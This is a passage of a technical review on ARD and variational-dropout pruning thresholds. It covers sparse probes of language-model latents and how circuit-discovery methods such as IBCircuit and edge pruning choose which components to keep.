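With exact evidence, the cutoff would stay at one standard error at any depth, so the increase comes entirely from the approximation. With two or more layers, the all-zero solution is also a local optimum no matter how strong the signal is, because a single weight cannot affect the output while the others are zero. Consistent with this, Molchanov and colleagues found that when they started from random weights, training deleted many of them before they had learned anything useful. Starting from a trained network helped, as did introducing the penalty gradually.

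Real networks have many paths that share weights, so the chain is only a rough guide, but experiments and theory support the same conclusion. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, generated data from a network and started the variational fit at that network's true weights, yet the fit still switched off many hidden units. They argued that so little data justified uncertainty about most of the output weights, rather than confidence that they were zero.

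Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, prove an extreme version for networks with one linear hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. The best variational solution has at most one active neuron, and it has none once the number of neurons exceeds

(n/σ²)² ‖R‖² / d,

where n is the number of observations, σ² the noise variance, d the number of inputs and R the vector of least-squares coefficients. With 100 observations, 10 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and coefficients of total length 1, the limit is 1,000 neurons. A wider network ignores the data completely, even though its inputs matter. The prior here is an ordinary Gaussian with a fixed variance, so this extreme sparsity involves no relevance determination at all.

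Researchers often counter such over-pruning by weakening the penalty. Kharitonov and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.05 for the VGG-type network. Zhang and Randrianarisoa explain that multiplying the penalty by T is equivalent to multiplying the assumed noise variance by T, so a factor of 0.05 has the opposite effect to noise inflation. For orthogonal linear features, it would lower the cutoff to 0.22 standard errors and keep 82% of the irrelevant features. It also reintroduces a penalty strength to tune, which standard ARD does not need.

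Redundancy must also play a part. The digit network has 266,200 weights for a task that a few thousand can handle, so many different small subsets of weights would work. A very sparse solution can therefore be a good compression even if it isn't the only one, or the one that an ordinary trained network uses.

### Do the α values fall into two groups?

The exact threshold would not matter if α were either very small or very large. Louizos and colleagues reported "two well separated clusters" for their two group priors, which supports this. They also plotted sparse variational dropout but did not make the same claim for it.

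*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) tested three thresholds on the digit network after retraining it with sparse variational dropout.

| Delete if log α is above | Weights kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48% | 98.42% |
| 2 | 1.50% | 98.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.90% | 98.13% |

The sparsities in these results differ by less than two percentage points (97.5%, 98.5% and 99.1%), but the number of surviving weights falls from about 6,600 to 2,400. The difference is small for someone compressing a network, but someone who wants to read through the surviving weights would have fewer than half as many to read.

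Results for larger networks were mixed. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, sparsity was nearly identical across a range of thresholds, but in a Transformer trained to translate English into German, both sparsity and translation quality varied with the threshold. The ResNet-50 result also depended on the starting value of the log noise variance. At −10 the network could not match normal accuracy, at −20 no weights were pruned, and −15 worked well.

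Even a clean gap would show only that the choice of threshold has little effect on which weights are pruned. In the linear calculation, moving the threshold from 3 to 2 removes less than 2% of the irrelevant weights, because ARD has already driven α to infinity for most of them. But nearly 30% of the irrelevant weights are still on the "signal" side of the gap.

### Is the posterior a real one?

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) objected to the log-uniform prior itself. The area under its density, 1/|w|, is infinite near zero, and it stays infinite after multiplying by any likelihood that is continuous and nonzero at w = 0. The posterior then cannot be normalized, so there is no distribution for q to approximate. This happens, for example, in logistic regression with one weight, where every label has probability one half at w = 0.

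Cutting the prior off just short of zero makes the posterior proper but does not fix the method, because as the cutoff approaches zero, nearly all the posterior probability concentrates near zero regardless of the data. Hron and colleagues call the resulting inferences severely pathological.

The ARD version avoids this objection because a Gaussian with any positive variance is a proper prior. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposed a similar repair. However, Kharitonov and colleagues' ARD version optimises the prior variances again, and so can overfit them. Molchanov and colleagues had presented avoiding this risk as an advantage of their fixed prior. The two versions compress networks almost equally well, so the dispute hardly matters for compression, but it does matter to anyone who wants to treat a surviving weight as probably relevant, because a probability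 of relevance requires a valid posterior.

### Comparison with deleting the smallest weights

The simplest alternative is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero until the network reaches a sparsity the user chooses. In more than 4,000 experiments, Gale and colleagues found that it matched or beat the more complex methods. On the Transformer, it beat variational dropout at every sparsity of 80% or more and trained 1.65 times as fast.

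Variational dropout did better on ResNet-50, where it kept accuracy above 70% with less than 4% of the weights. It pruned the first and last layers less than the others, while magnitude pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer. When Gale and colleagues protected those two layers by hand and trained for longer, magnitude pruning did better at all but the highest sparsities. The learned variances were useful for deciding where to prune, but a simple rule provided most of the same benefit.

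The two methods can also agree on which weights to delete. If all the weights have similar noise, ranking them by α is the same as ranking them by size, since log α = log v − log μ². *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) notes that the two rules behave very similarly on convolutional networks, though not on Transformers. It adds that an advantage of variational dropout is that many weights can be removed immediately after training with little loss, while magnitude pruning needs further training to recover.

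A recent study updates this comparison. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained variational versions of three image classifiers, deleted 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and repeated this for 20 levels of sparsity. They compared three scores:

- |μ|/√v, which equals 1/√α
- |μ| alone
- √(μ² + v)

The first two gave similar accuracy, and Kuhn and colleagues conclude that pruning should rely mainly on magnitude. The third did badly on a vision transformer. It is also the standard deviation that an ARD prior would learn for the weight, but its poor result does not necessarily count against ranking weights by prior variance. With an ordinary fixed prior, a useless weight can keep a large v and score highly, whereas under ARD its v would shrink.

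Other current work still combines a shrinkage prior with a separate pruning rule. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) prunes networks explicitly after training. Pruned networks with a plain Gaussian prior deteriorate fastest, and a horseshoe-type prior loses some of its advantage when the inputs are correlated. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to pruning without a threshold because it removes hidden units during training. It measures sparsity by counting weights below 10⁻⁵, which is small enough to resemble a numerical cutoff.

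### Using the evidence to prepare a network for pruning

*Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (Dhahri, Immer and colleagues, 2024) uses the evidence to shrink unneeded weights and another rule to delete them, whereas classical ARD does both together. It adjusts a separate prior variance for each weight during training and approximates the evidence with the Laplace method, which fits a Gaussian around the current weights using the curvature of the loss.

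After training, each weight was scored by its squared value times its posterior precision. In the version with independent weights, this score is μ²/v, or 1/α. The user sets a target sparsity, which fixes the threshold. The table shows a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three deletion rules.

| Rule | 80% deleted, ordinary training | 80% deleted, evidence training | 95% deleted, ordinary training | 95% deleted, evidence training |
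|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1/α | 88.1% | 90.8% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| Smallest weights | 88.2% | 91.6% | 32.9% | 81.8% |
| Random | 11.3% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

At 95% sparsity, training with the evidence improved magnitude pruning by 49 percentage points, and switching from magnitude to the α score added another 8. At 80% sparsity, magnitude was slightly better than the α score. The learned variances therefore helped more by making the network easy to prune than by identifying which weights to delete. They did not determine how many weights to delete.

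### Pruning during training and explaining a fixed network

All these methods change the weights of the network they prune. When one weight is removed during training, the others can adjust to compensate, so the remaining weights form a solution that may never have existed in the original network. Gale and colleagues found that a translation model still performed surprisingly well when weights were deleted at random during training, and suggested that the model was recovering from the damage as it trained. Deleting weights at random after training, as in the last row of the table, reduced the ResNet's accuracy to chance. The fact that a weight remains after training is therefore weak evidence that it mattered beforehand.

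Compression and explanation also have different goals. A compressed image classifier must still recognise every class, so it keeps the parts needed for any of them. An explanation usually concerns one behaviour, and a part that is essential to the network as a whole may be irrelevant to that behaviour.

Timans and colleagues used a form of ARD to fit a new linear layer on 384 features from DINO-2, a pretrained vision network that they kept fixed. The layer estimates the size of a crowd from a photograph, and very few feature directions were enough for good performance. Because this is a linear regression on frozen activations, the closed-form theory applies again, and the result describes what DINO-2's features contain rather than a retrained network.

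They measured sparsity without a threshold by treating each prior variance as a share of the total and computing an effective number of features from the entropy of those shares. This measure gives little weight to remaining features with small prior variances. If five features had a prior variance of 1 and another hundred had 0.001, the effective number would be 5.8, although all 105 features would remain in the model.

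## Can ARD pick out the activations that predict a behaviour?

No published study appears to have used classical ARD to pick out which hidden units or latents of a language model predict a behaviour. The closest evidence comes from probes with related priors and from methods that select latents with the lasso or keep a preset number of them. A linear probe is usually too simple to describe what a network computes, and theory predicts that ARD can then keep latents the network never uses, and that collecting more data makes their relevance look more certain.

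### What changes when the target comes from a network

A researcher runs the network on n prompts and, for each prompt, records the activations of d hidden units or latents, usually at the last word or averaged over the whole prompt. The researcher then chooses a target and fits the linear model to predict it, with a separate ARD prior on each weight.

The target can be a human label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The fit then shows which activations carry information about grammar, and annotators' mistakes act as ordinary noise. The target can also be the network's own output, such as its log-odds of refusing a request. This target has no measurement noise, so any error in the fit comes from the probe. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* about their own method, which fits lasso regressions among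 latents. They call the residual "linearization error", the gap between the network's nonlinear computation and its best linear approximation.

Prompts are also cheap compared with patients or brain scans, so a researcher can often collect more observations than there are features.

In a typical transformer, the scores for the next word are exact linear functions of the final normalised activations, so ARD would recover the weights perfectly given enough prompts. It would probably also keep every unit, because training doesn't normally make any of these weights exactly zero. So even with noise-free data, the answer can be correct but far too long to serve as an explanation.

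When the inputs are autoencoder latents or activations from an earlier layer, some error remains however many prompts the researcher collects, because the autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly and the layers in between are nonlinear. Unused latents are rarely statistically independent of everything the network uses. When one is, the remaining error acts like noise on its weight, and plain ARD keeps the latent about 31.7% of the time, as before.

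### More data can confirm the wrong latent

Suppose latent A takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the network's output is 1 when A equals 2 and 0 otherwise. Latent B is 1 on half of the prompts where A equals 2, and 0 on all other prompts. The network does not use B, so changing B would not change the output.

A linear probe with an intercept has its smallest squared error at

prediction = −1/7 + (3/7)A + (2/7)B.

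| A | B | Network's output | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A straight line in A cannot fit the jump between A = 1 and A = 2, so it predicts too little when A equals 2. B fires only when A equals 2, so a positive weight on B partly corrects this. The remaining error has a variance of 1/21, which gives B's weight a standard error of about 0.70/√n.

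| Prompts | Weight on B | Standard error | Weight in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.007 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29 | 0.0007 | 408 |

As the data grow, B's weight settles at 2/7, whereas with noise alone it would shrink towards zero. A cutoff in standard errors therefore won't remove B when the data set is large. A size threshold doesn't help much either, since A's weight is only 1.5 times B's. The researcher can fix this by improving the model. Adding a feature that equals 1 when A is 2 makes the fit exact, and B's weight falls to zero.

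B is correlated with A in this example, but the problem can also arise when the two neurons are uncorrelated. For instance, a neuron might equal −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the network might output its absolute value. A second neuron that happens to equal this absolute value is uncorrelated with the first, yet ARD would give it all the weight.

Smaller biases of this kind could be widespread. Suppose the latents and the error all have a standard deviation of 1, and model error gives an unused latent a weight of 0.005. Plain ARD would keep that latent 38% of the time with 10,000 prompts, 72% with 100,000 and almost always with a million. With a million prompts, even a cutoff of four standard errors would keep it 84% of the time, but a size threshold of 0.01 would remove it.

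Model error can also be concentrated in a few prompts. If a probe is exactly right on 95% of prompts and wrong by the same large amount on the other 5%, each large error is about 4.5 times the overall standard deviation of the errors. ARD keeps a latent that fires on only one prompt if that prompt is among the 5%, and the latent's estimate will be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. With 1,000 such latents, about 50 would pass a cutoff of four standard errors. If the errors were Gaussian, the average would be 0.06. Many latents fire rarely, so the false positive rates calculated earlier may be much too low for them.

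Timans and colleagues address uneven errors by giving each observation its own noise variance, which ARD learns along with the prior variances. Observations that the model fits badly get a large noise variance and so count for less. On three data sets in which they corrupted 10% of the targets, this reduced the prediction error by 18% to 73%, depending on the data set and the algorithm. The method suits data with mistaken labels, but it is riskier when the target is a network's output. Those outputs aren't corrupted, and the prompts that the probe fits badly may be the ones on which the network does something the probe has missed.

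### A probe that pruned its own neurons

The best-known early use of ARD-like priors in probing is in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), which measures how well ELMo, a language model from 2018, encodes linguistic properties. A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a large enough probe can also learn arbitrary labels. Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. This codelength is the negative of the evidence lower bound, so training the variational probe minimises it.

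Their first task was to predict the part of speech of each word, using about 950,000 training words. In a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The probe started with ELMo's 1,024 activations as inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They used the sparsity priors of Bayesian compression on its weights to remove whole inputs and neurons.

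| ELMo layer and task | Accuracy | Codelength (kilobits) | Inputs kept | Hidden neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, part of speech | 93.5% | 163 | 406 | 33 and 49 |
| Layer 0, random tags | 96.3% | 267 | 427 | 214 and 137 |
| Layer 1, part of speech | 97.7% | 85 | 664 | 55 and 35 |
| Layer 1, random tags | 92.2% | 470 | 824 | 272 and 260 |
| Layer 2, part of speech | 97.3% | 103 | 750 | 75 and 41 |
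| Layer 2, random tags | 88.7% | 612 | 815 | 308 and 481 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed far more hidden neurons and a longer code for the random tags. Voita and Titov present the smaller architecture as a by-product of training, obtained without human guidance. The compression method they adopted needs a cutoff for counting a neuron as removed, but they do not state the one they used.

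The hidden neurons belong to the probe, so their number reflects how complicated the probe's rule had to be. The surviving inputs are parts of ELMo, and they are much harder to interpret. Layer 0 had the fewest surviving inputs for parts of speech, even though it encoded them worst as measured by codelength, so having few surviving inputs is not evidence that a layer represents a property cleanly.

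A second set of experiments makes the surviving inputs look even less informative. Voita and Titov trained probes for seven tasks on ELMo and on a version with all the weights above layer 0 replaced by random ones. The table gives the share of layer 1 inputs that survived, calculated from the architectures they report. For tasks with two phrases, it counts the inputs for both.

| Task | Training examples | Inputs kept, trained ELMo | Inputs kept, random weights |
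|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2,070,382 | 86% | 86% |
| Type of phrase | 1,851,590 | 99% | 98% |
| Semantic role | 598,983 | 80% | 75% |
| Coreference | 207,830 | 48% | 35% |
| Grammatical dependency | 203,919 | 61% | 58% |
| Named entity | 128,738 | 50% | 54% |
| Relation between nouns | 6,851 | 14% | 15% |

Except in coreference, the probe kept about as many inputs from the trained network as from the random one. The amount of data seems to matter much more. The probe kept 14% of the inputs in the task with the fewest examples and over 85% in the two tasks with the most. The tasks also differ in difficulty and number of labels, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of sample size, but we would expect this pattern if more data let weaker weights pass the cutoff. The codelengths did differ between the two networks. For part of speech at layer 1, the codelength was 209 kilobits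 for the trained network and 273 for the random one.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a variational codelength. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared it with a prequential code, which trains a model on the first part of the data, uses it to encode the next part, and repeats. For the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best variational code needed 89.0 kilobits and the prequential code 45.3. A code that gives every class the same probability would need 166. On handwritten digits, the variational code was more than five times as long as the prequential one. The networks with the shortest variational codes were also smaller and less accurate than those chosen in the usual way.

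This matters for selection because the variational objective penalizes each weight the model keeps. If the penalty is too high, the method will remove useful weights, as in the over-pruned networks described earlier. Voita and Titov found much better agreement in their probes, with 85 kilobits for the variational code and 96 for the prequential code at layer 1. They suggest that the earlier result may reflect the variational method Blier and Ollivier used. The agreement supports the total codelength, but a probe could reach the same total with a different set of inputs.

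Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, came closer to ARD by making the probe linear. They trained probes for nine tasks on 290 checkpoints of the language model BERT. All the weights from one input dimension share a scale z, with a prior proportional to

(1/|z|) × N(w | 0, z²).

This is an ARD prior on a group of weights with z² as the prior variance, plus the log-uniform prior used in variational dropout. It differs from classical ARD mainly in approximating the posterior over z instead of maximising the evidence over it.

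Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used these probes to follow how linguistic information appears during training and how much different tasks share. They compared codelengths and the angles between the probes' weight matrices, so they didn't need a list of surviving dimensions. Such a list would also be hard to map onto BERT's units, because the probe first takes a weighted average over all the layers, so that dimension 300 of the average, for example, mixes thirteen different activations.

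Classical ARD is more common for recordings of biological brains than for artificial networks. For example, *Robust Sparse Bayesian Learning Based on Minimum Error Entropy* (2025) applies a variant to decoding brain activity. In the standard method, as the paper describes it, practitioners prune a feature once its inverse prior variance exceeds a "predetermined threshold". The nearest case for artificial networks is the crowd-counting layer that Timans and colleagues fitted, but that task had no known list of correct features against which to count errors.

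### How current methods choose the number of latents

Researchers today mostly set the number of latents they select, either directly or through a penalty. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, it ranked the latents by the difference between their average activations in the two classes and kept the top k. It then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to those latents, choosing the penalty strength on validation data. The main experiments used k = 16 for probes that people could read and k = 128 for better predictions.

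Probes with more latents (larger k) generally predicted better, so predictive accuracy did not show how many latents to use. But probes with fewer latents sometimes generalised better. When the researchers changed the kind of prompt, probes with only the most relevant latent did better than probes with eight on two of three tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. To find the most relevant latent, they asked another language model to rank written descriptions of the latents, which provided evidence that the regression weights could not.

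The initial ranking scores each latent alone, so it can drop a latent that helps only in combination with others, and it can keep several that carry the same information. ARD would avoid these problems because it fits all the latents together. But an initial cut keeps the regression small, and a researcher with hundreds of thousands of latents would probably need one before running ARD too.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) lets the user choose an acceptable share of false positives. It first keeps the k latents with the highest average activation, where the user sets k, then compares each with a knockoff, the kind of synthetic copy described earlier. The number of latents finally selected depends on the data. Filtering by average activation can discard a latent that rarely fires but matters greatly when it does.

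Knockoffs can in principle handle the model error in the example above. A proper knockoff of B would also fire on half of the prompts where A equals 2. It would make up the same shortfall in the linear fit and get the same weight on average, so B would look no better than its copy. But the copies must reproduce the full pattern of dependence between latents. If they matched only the averages and covariances, as Gaussian knockoffs do, the copy's weight would tend to zero as the data grew while B's stayed at 2/7, and B would look like a genuine discovery.

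The lasso method of Yin and colleagues works through a network layer by layer. One set of regressions predicts each latent from the latents in the previous layer, and another predicts the target from the latents in a chosen layer. The penalty strength λ controls how many coefficients are nonzero, and the researcher ranks the latents with nonzero coefficients by the size of those coefficients. When the task was to predict people's professions from short biographies, the method selected 41 latents in Pythia-70M, 55 in Gemma-2-2b and 59 in Gemma-2-9b.

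Yin and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 small represents grammatical acceptability, using 8,551 sentences and 32,768 latents per layer. Prompts may be easy to produce, but a labelled data set can still have fewer examples than there are latents. They chose which latents to show in the published diagram for their readability, without a fixed number per layer or a common coefficient threshold. One link in the diagram runs from a latent for hunger and thirst to a latent for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and attribute it to the two ideas appearing together in the data. Regression with either the lasso or ARD cannot distinguish such a link from a real one.

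The same study provides rare evidence on error rates, because it also tested the method on small transformers with known circuits, using the networks' own components in place of latents. In 16 synthetic cases, the lasso added an average of 0.44 false connections per circuit and missed 1.90 of the roughly 3.3 true ones, or more than half. Intervention-based methods made a similar mix of errors. If the results for orthogonal features carry over, plain ARD should instead produce many false positives and few misses, but nobody appears to have run it on the same networks.

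### An experiment that would settle the question

To count errors, a researcher has to know which latents matter. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose 20 at random from 16,384 real latents recorded on real prompts, and compute an artificial target from those 20 alone. Because the latents are real, they keep all their correlations and rare firings.

The target should come in three versions, each of which tests a different part of the theory:

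1. **An exact weighted sum of the 20 latents.** With more prompts than latents and no exact duplicates, ARD should recover the list perfectly. Any extra survivors must come from the algorithm or its settings, such as a numerical cutoff that is too loose or too few iterations.
2. **The same sum with Gaussian noise.** This tests whether plain ARD still keeps about 31.7% of the irrelevant latents when the latents are correlated.
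3. **A nonlinear function without noise.** For example, each planted latent could count only when it exceeds a threshold. This tests the effect of a probe that is too simple.

For each version, the researcher would vary the number of prompts from a few thousand to a million, and the planted weights from barely detectable to obvious. They would then count false positives and false negatives at cutoffs from one to six standard errors and at a range of size thresholds. How the errors change with the amount of data would show where they come from.

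| Main source of error | False positives as prompts increase | Effect of a cutoff at four standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | Stay near 31.7% of irrelevant latents | Removes nearly all of them |
| Model error | Rise | Works less well as data increase |
| Near-copies of relevant latents | Fall slowly, and most come with a missed latent | Little help with strong effects |

The lasso, the top-k ranking and knockoffs should be run on the same data, with their settings chosen without access to the planted list. ARD should be run with more than one algorithm. On one data set with 256 features, Timans and colleagues found that the effective share of features was 7% with MacKay's update and 29% with expectation-maximisation, although the prediction error was almost the same. If a study reported only one algorithm, readers could not tell whether its list came from the ARD prior or from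 the algorithm.

The planted test treats the recorded latents as the true units, but a real autoencoder may have learned the wrong ones. A further test could use the artificial activations from *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which have 768 dimensions and are generated from a known dictionary of concepts, with about 60 active at a time. When the dictionary had 3,072 concepts, the latents of a standard autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true concepts. With about 12,000 concepts, the average was 0.37, and for another common autoencoder design it was 0.18. Fitting ARD first to the true concepts and then to the learned latents would show how many of the errors come from the autoencoder.

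With 16,384 latents, each step of a standard ARD algorithm takes a few trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds, so computation is not a serious obstacle. The last stage would replace the artificial target with the output of a small transformer whose circuit is known. The researcher could compare ARD's list with the parts that the network uses, and then check the list by intervening on those parts.

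## Does learning a noise level for each component isolate a circuit?

Learning a noise level for each component ranks the components by how much the network's output depends on them, but the researcher still has to choose how many to include in the circuit. Unlike a probe, the method intervenes on the network, so it can discount components that only correlate with the behaviour.

### Replacing activations with noise

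The network's weights stay fixed. For each component, such as an attention head, the researcher measures the mean μ and variance σ² of its activation h over a set of inputs, and then replaces h with

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The gate λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the component works normally, and at 0 the rest of the network receives only noise from it. Training adjusts all the gates together and raises the noise share, 1 − λ, wherever the output does not suffer.

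For example, replacing the unused latent B from the previous section with noise would leave the output unchanged, so training can close its gate.

As in ARD, each component has its own learned number, and a component that contributes too little to outweigh its penalty moves towards a default state. But this method adds noise to activations, whereas variational dropout adds it to weights. The weights are already known, so there is no evidence to maximise, and the researcher has to set the strength of the penalty. ARD's cutoff of one standard error and its false positive rate of 31.7% therefore do not apply here.

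### The earlier version for images

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced this mixture to find which regions of an image a trained classifier relies on. They placed gates at one layer of the network, with a separate gate for each channel and position, and minimised

classification loss + β × information.

The information term is an upper bound on how much the noisy activations reveal about the original ones. The main version fits the gates to each image separately, starting with them almost fully open and taking ten optimisation steps. Adding up the information at each position gives a heat map measured in bits.

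The maps located objects well. Schulz and colleagues counted the pixels in a box drawn around the object, then selected the same number of highest-scoring pixels from the map. On the ResNet-50 classifier, 62% of the selected pixels fell inside the box, compared with 47% for the best competing method.

However, the gated network did not always behave like the original. Without noise, ResNet-50 classified 76% of the images correctly. At the preferred value of β, it classified 98% correctly, because the gates could remove evidence against the right label. Accuracy fell to 43% when β was ten times larger.

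If a region carries zero information, the network does not need it for the prediction. Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use that region when there is no noise. For example, in a picture with two dogs, the gates may discard one of them. A heat map can show degrees of relevance as shades, but to identify a circuit we have to decide whether to include each component.

### IBCircuit step by step

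Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, applied the same mixture to the language model GPT-2. The method has four steps:

1. Give each attention head a gate λ = sigmoid(ω), where ω is a learned number. To find a circuit of connections, give each connection a gate instead.
2. Run the model on prompts for the task and mix each activation with noise, using the mean and variance from the current batch.
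3. Adjust all the gates together to minimise the divergence of the noisy output from the original output, plus β times a penalty on the information that passes through the gates.
4. Sort the gates and keep at most k of the largest.

The first part of the objective compares the noisy network's output with the original network's output, not with the correct answer. The gates therefore can't improve the objective by correcting the original network's mistakes, as they could in the image method.

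The penalty for one component is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its mixed activation from pure noise:

−log(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² − 1]/2 + λ²(h − μ)²/2σ².

It is zero when the gate is closed and grows without limit as the gate opens fully.

Bian and colleagues' formula for the whole network is wrong as printed, because it takes the logarithm of A = −Σ(1 − λᵢ), which is negative. Dropping the minus sign does not fix it, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. For 144 independent heads, the penalty would then be about 72 when every head is pure noise and about 0.5 when nearly every head works normally, which would push the gates open. Anyone reusing the method should add up the penalties for the individual components and check which version their code computes.

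### Why the gates never close

A sigmoid never reaches zero, so after step 3 every head still passes some signal. The circuit exists only after step 4, which acts as a selection threshold.

Allowing the gates to reach zero would not solve the problem. Suppose the components contribute to the output independently and their effects add up. Let g be the rise in the first part of the objective when one component becomes pure noise. With the gate at λ, the rise is g(1 − λ)². Averaged over inputs, the penalty is

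−log(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ),

which is about 1.5λ² for small λ. Opening a closed gate slightly therefore gains about 2gλ and costs about 1.5βλ². When λ is small enough, the gain is always larger, so the best gate is above zero for every component that has any effect at all. ARD has a built-in cutoff because its penalty rises in a straight line from a prior variance of zero. This penalty starts out flat.

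| Effect of the component (g/β) | Best gate λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

The gates rise smoothly with the size of the effect, so there is no natural gap for a cutoff. Changing β moves all the gates but keeps their order the same, so k alone determines which components are kept. In a real network the effects interact, and β can also change the order.

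The noise method also treats near-copies differently than ARD does. If the output depends equally on two components that carry the same signal, ARD usually keeps one and deletes the other. In the additive case, the noise method's unique best solution gives the two components equal gates, so a cut will usually keep both or remove both.

### Results on GPT-2

Bian and colleagues tested two well-studied tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the model should continue with "Mary". In the greater-than task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the model should complete the year with a number above 41.

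The first test compared the selected heads with circuits that earlier researchers had identified. IBCircuit recovered the IOI circuit better than ACDC and the other baselines, but ACDC did better on the greater-than task.

They then measured how well the selected heads performed the tasks. On IOI, IBCircuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the other methods when few heads remained, and less strongly above 90 heads. On greater-than, it was comparable to ACDC above 70 heads and worse with fewer. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so ACDC did better on greater-than at every size that would make a short explanation. The authors suggest that greater-than is harder for IBCircuit because the task has many correct answers.

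IBCircuit did better with connections than with heads, beating ACDC and the gradient-based method EAP on both tasks. Bian and colleagues also ran the IOI test on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2,235,025 connections in their graph. IBCircuit outperformed EAP when they kept 30,000 to 70,000 connections, about 1.3% to 3.1% of the total. So the method can run on a larger model, but even a circuit of 30,000 connections is too large for a person to read through.

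### Masks that can reach exact zero

A hard-concrete mask is an alternative to the sigmoid gate. During training, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution that the program can shift towards either end. It stretches the number to between −0.1 and 1.1, then clips it to between 0 and 1, so any draw below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and any draw above 11/12 becomes exactly 1.

Bian and colleagues tried this mask in their method on the greater-than task. It gave better task scores than Gaussian noise with fewer than about 45 heads, and worse scores with more. At the smaller sizes, all the versions produced outputs far from the original model's, so they give little weight to that part of the comparison. It would matter more to a researcher who wants a short list of heads.

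*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts hard-concrete masks on the connections of a frozen model. When a mask closes a connection, the receiving component instead gets the activation from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with a different name. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, the method found circuits that were as faithful as those of the next-best method and had 2.65 times fewer connections. It also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs.

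Even here, the user sets the size of the circuit. Training pushes the share of removed connections towards a target, and Bhaskar and colleagues then turn the remaining fractional masks into zeros and ones with a threshold such as 0.5. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) makes this choice more explicit by searching for the threshold that removes about 98% of the connections.

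Learned masks seem to help with components that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that on IOI, attribution patching, which scores components with gradients, discards some cooperating heads at high sparsity, while a hybrid that finishes with edge pruning keeps them.

### What other circuit methods use as a cutoff

Other methods apply the cutoff to different quantities. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) build circuits from autoencoder latents. They estimate how much the model's output would change if each latent took its value from a contrasting prompt, and keep the latents whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. For the circuits they studied by hand, they tuned the threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable.

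An attribution graph shows how latents affect one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, score each node by adding up the strength of all its paths to the output. They keep the highest-scoring nodes until these account for about 80% of the total influence, and then keep the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds "arbitrary" and chose them by hand. For one prompt about an acronym, they report how the threshold changes the graph:

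| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from deleted nodes and reconstruction errors. Moving from 80% to 90% makes the graph two and a half times as large, and neither setting is more correct.

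In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set the cutoff by performance. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero, leaving as few as about 1 in 1,000 nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned an on-off mask over the nodes and then searched for the smallest number of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

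The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The search left in a few nodes that had almost no effect, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. They also tried pruning with hard-concrete masks but could not get better results than with their own method.

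| Method | Rule for the final set | What the researcher chooses |
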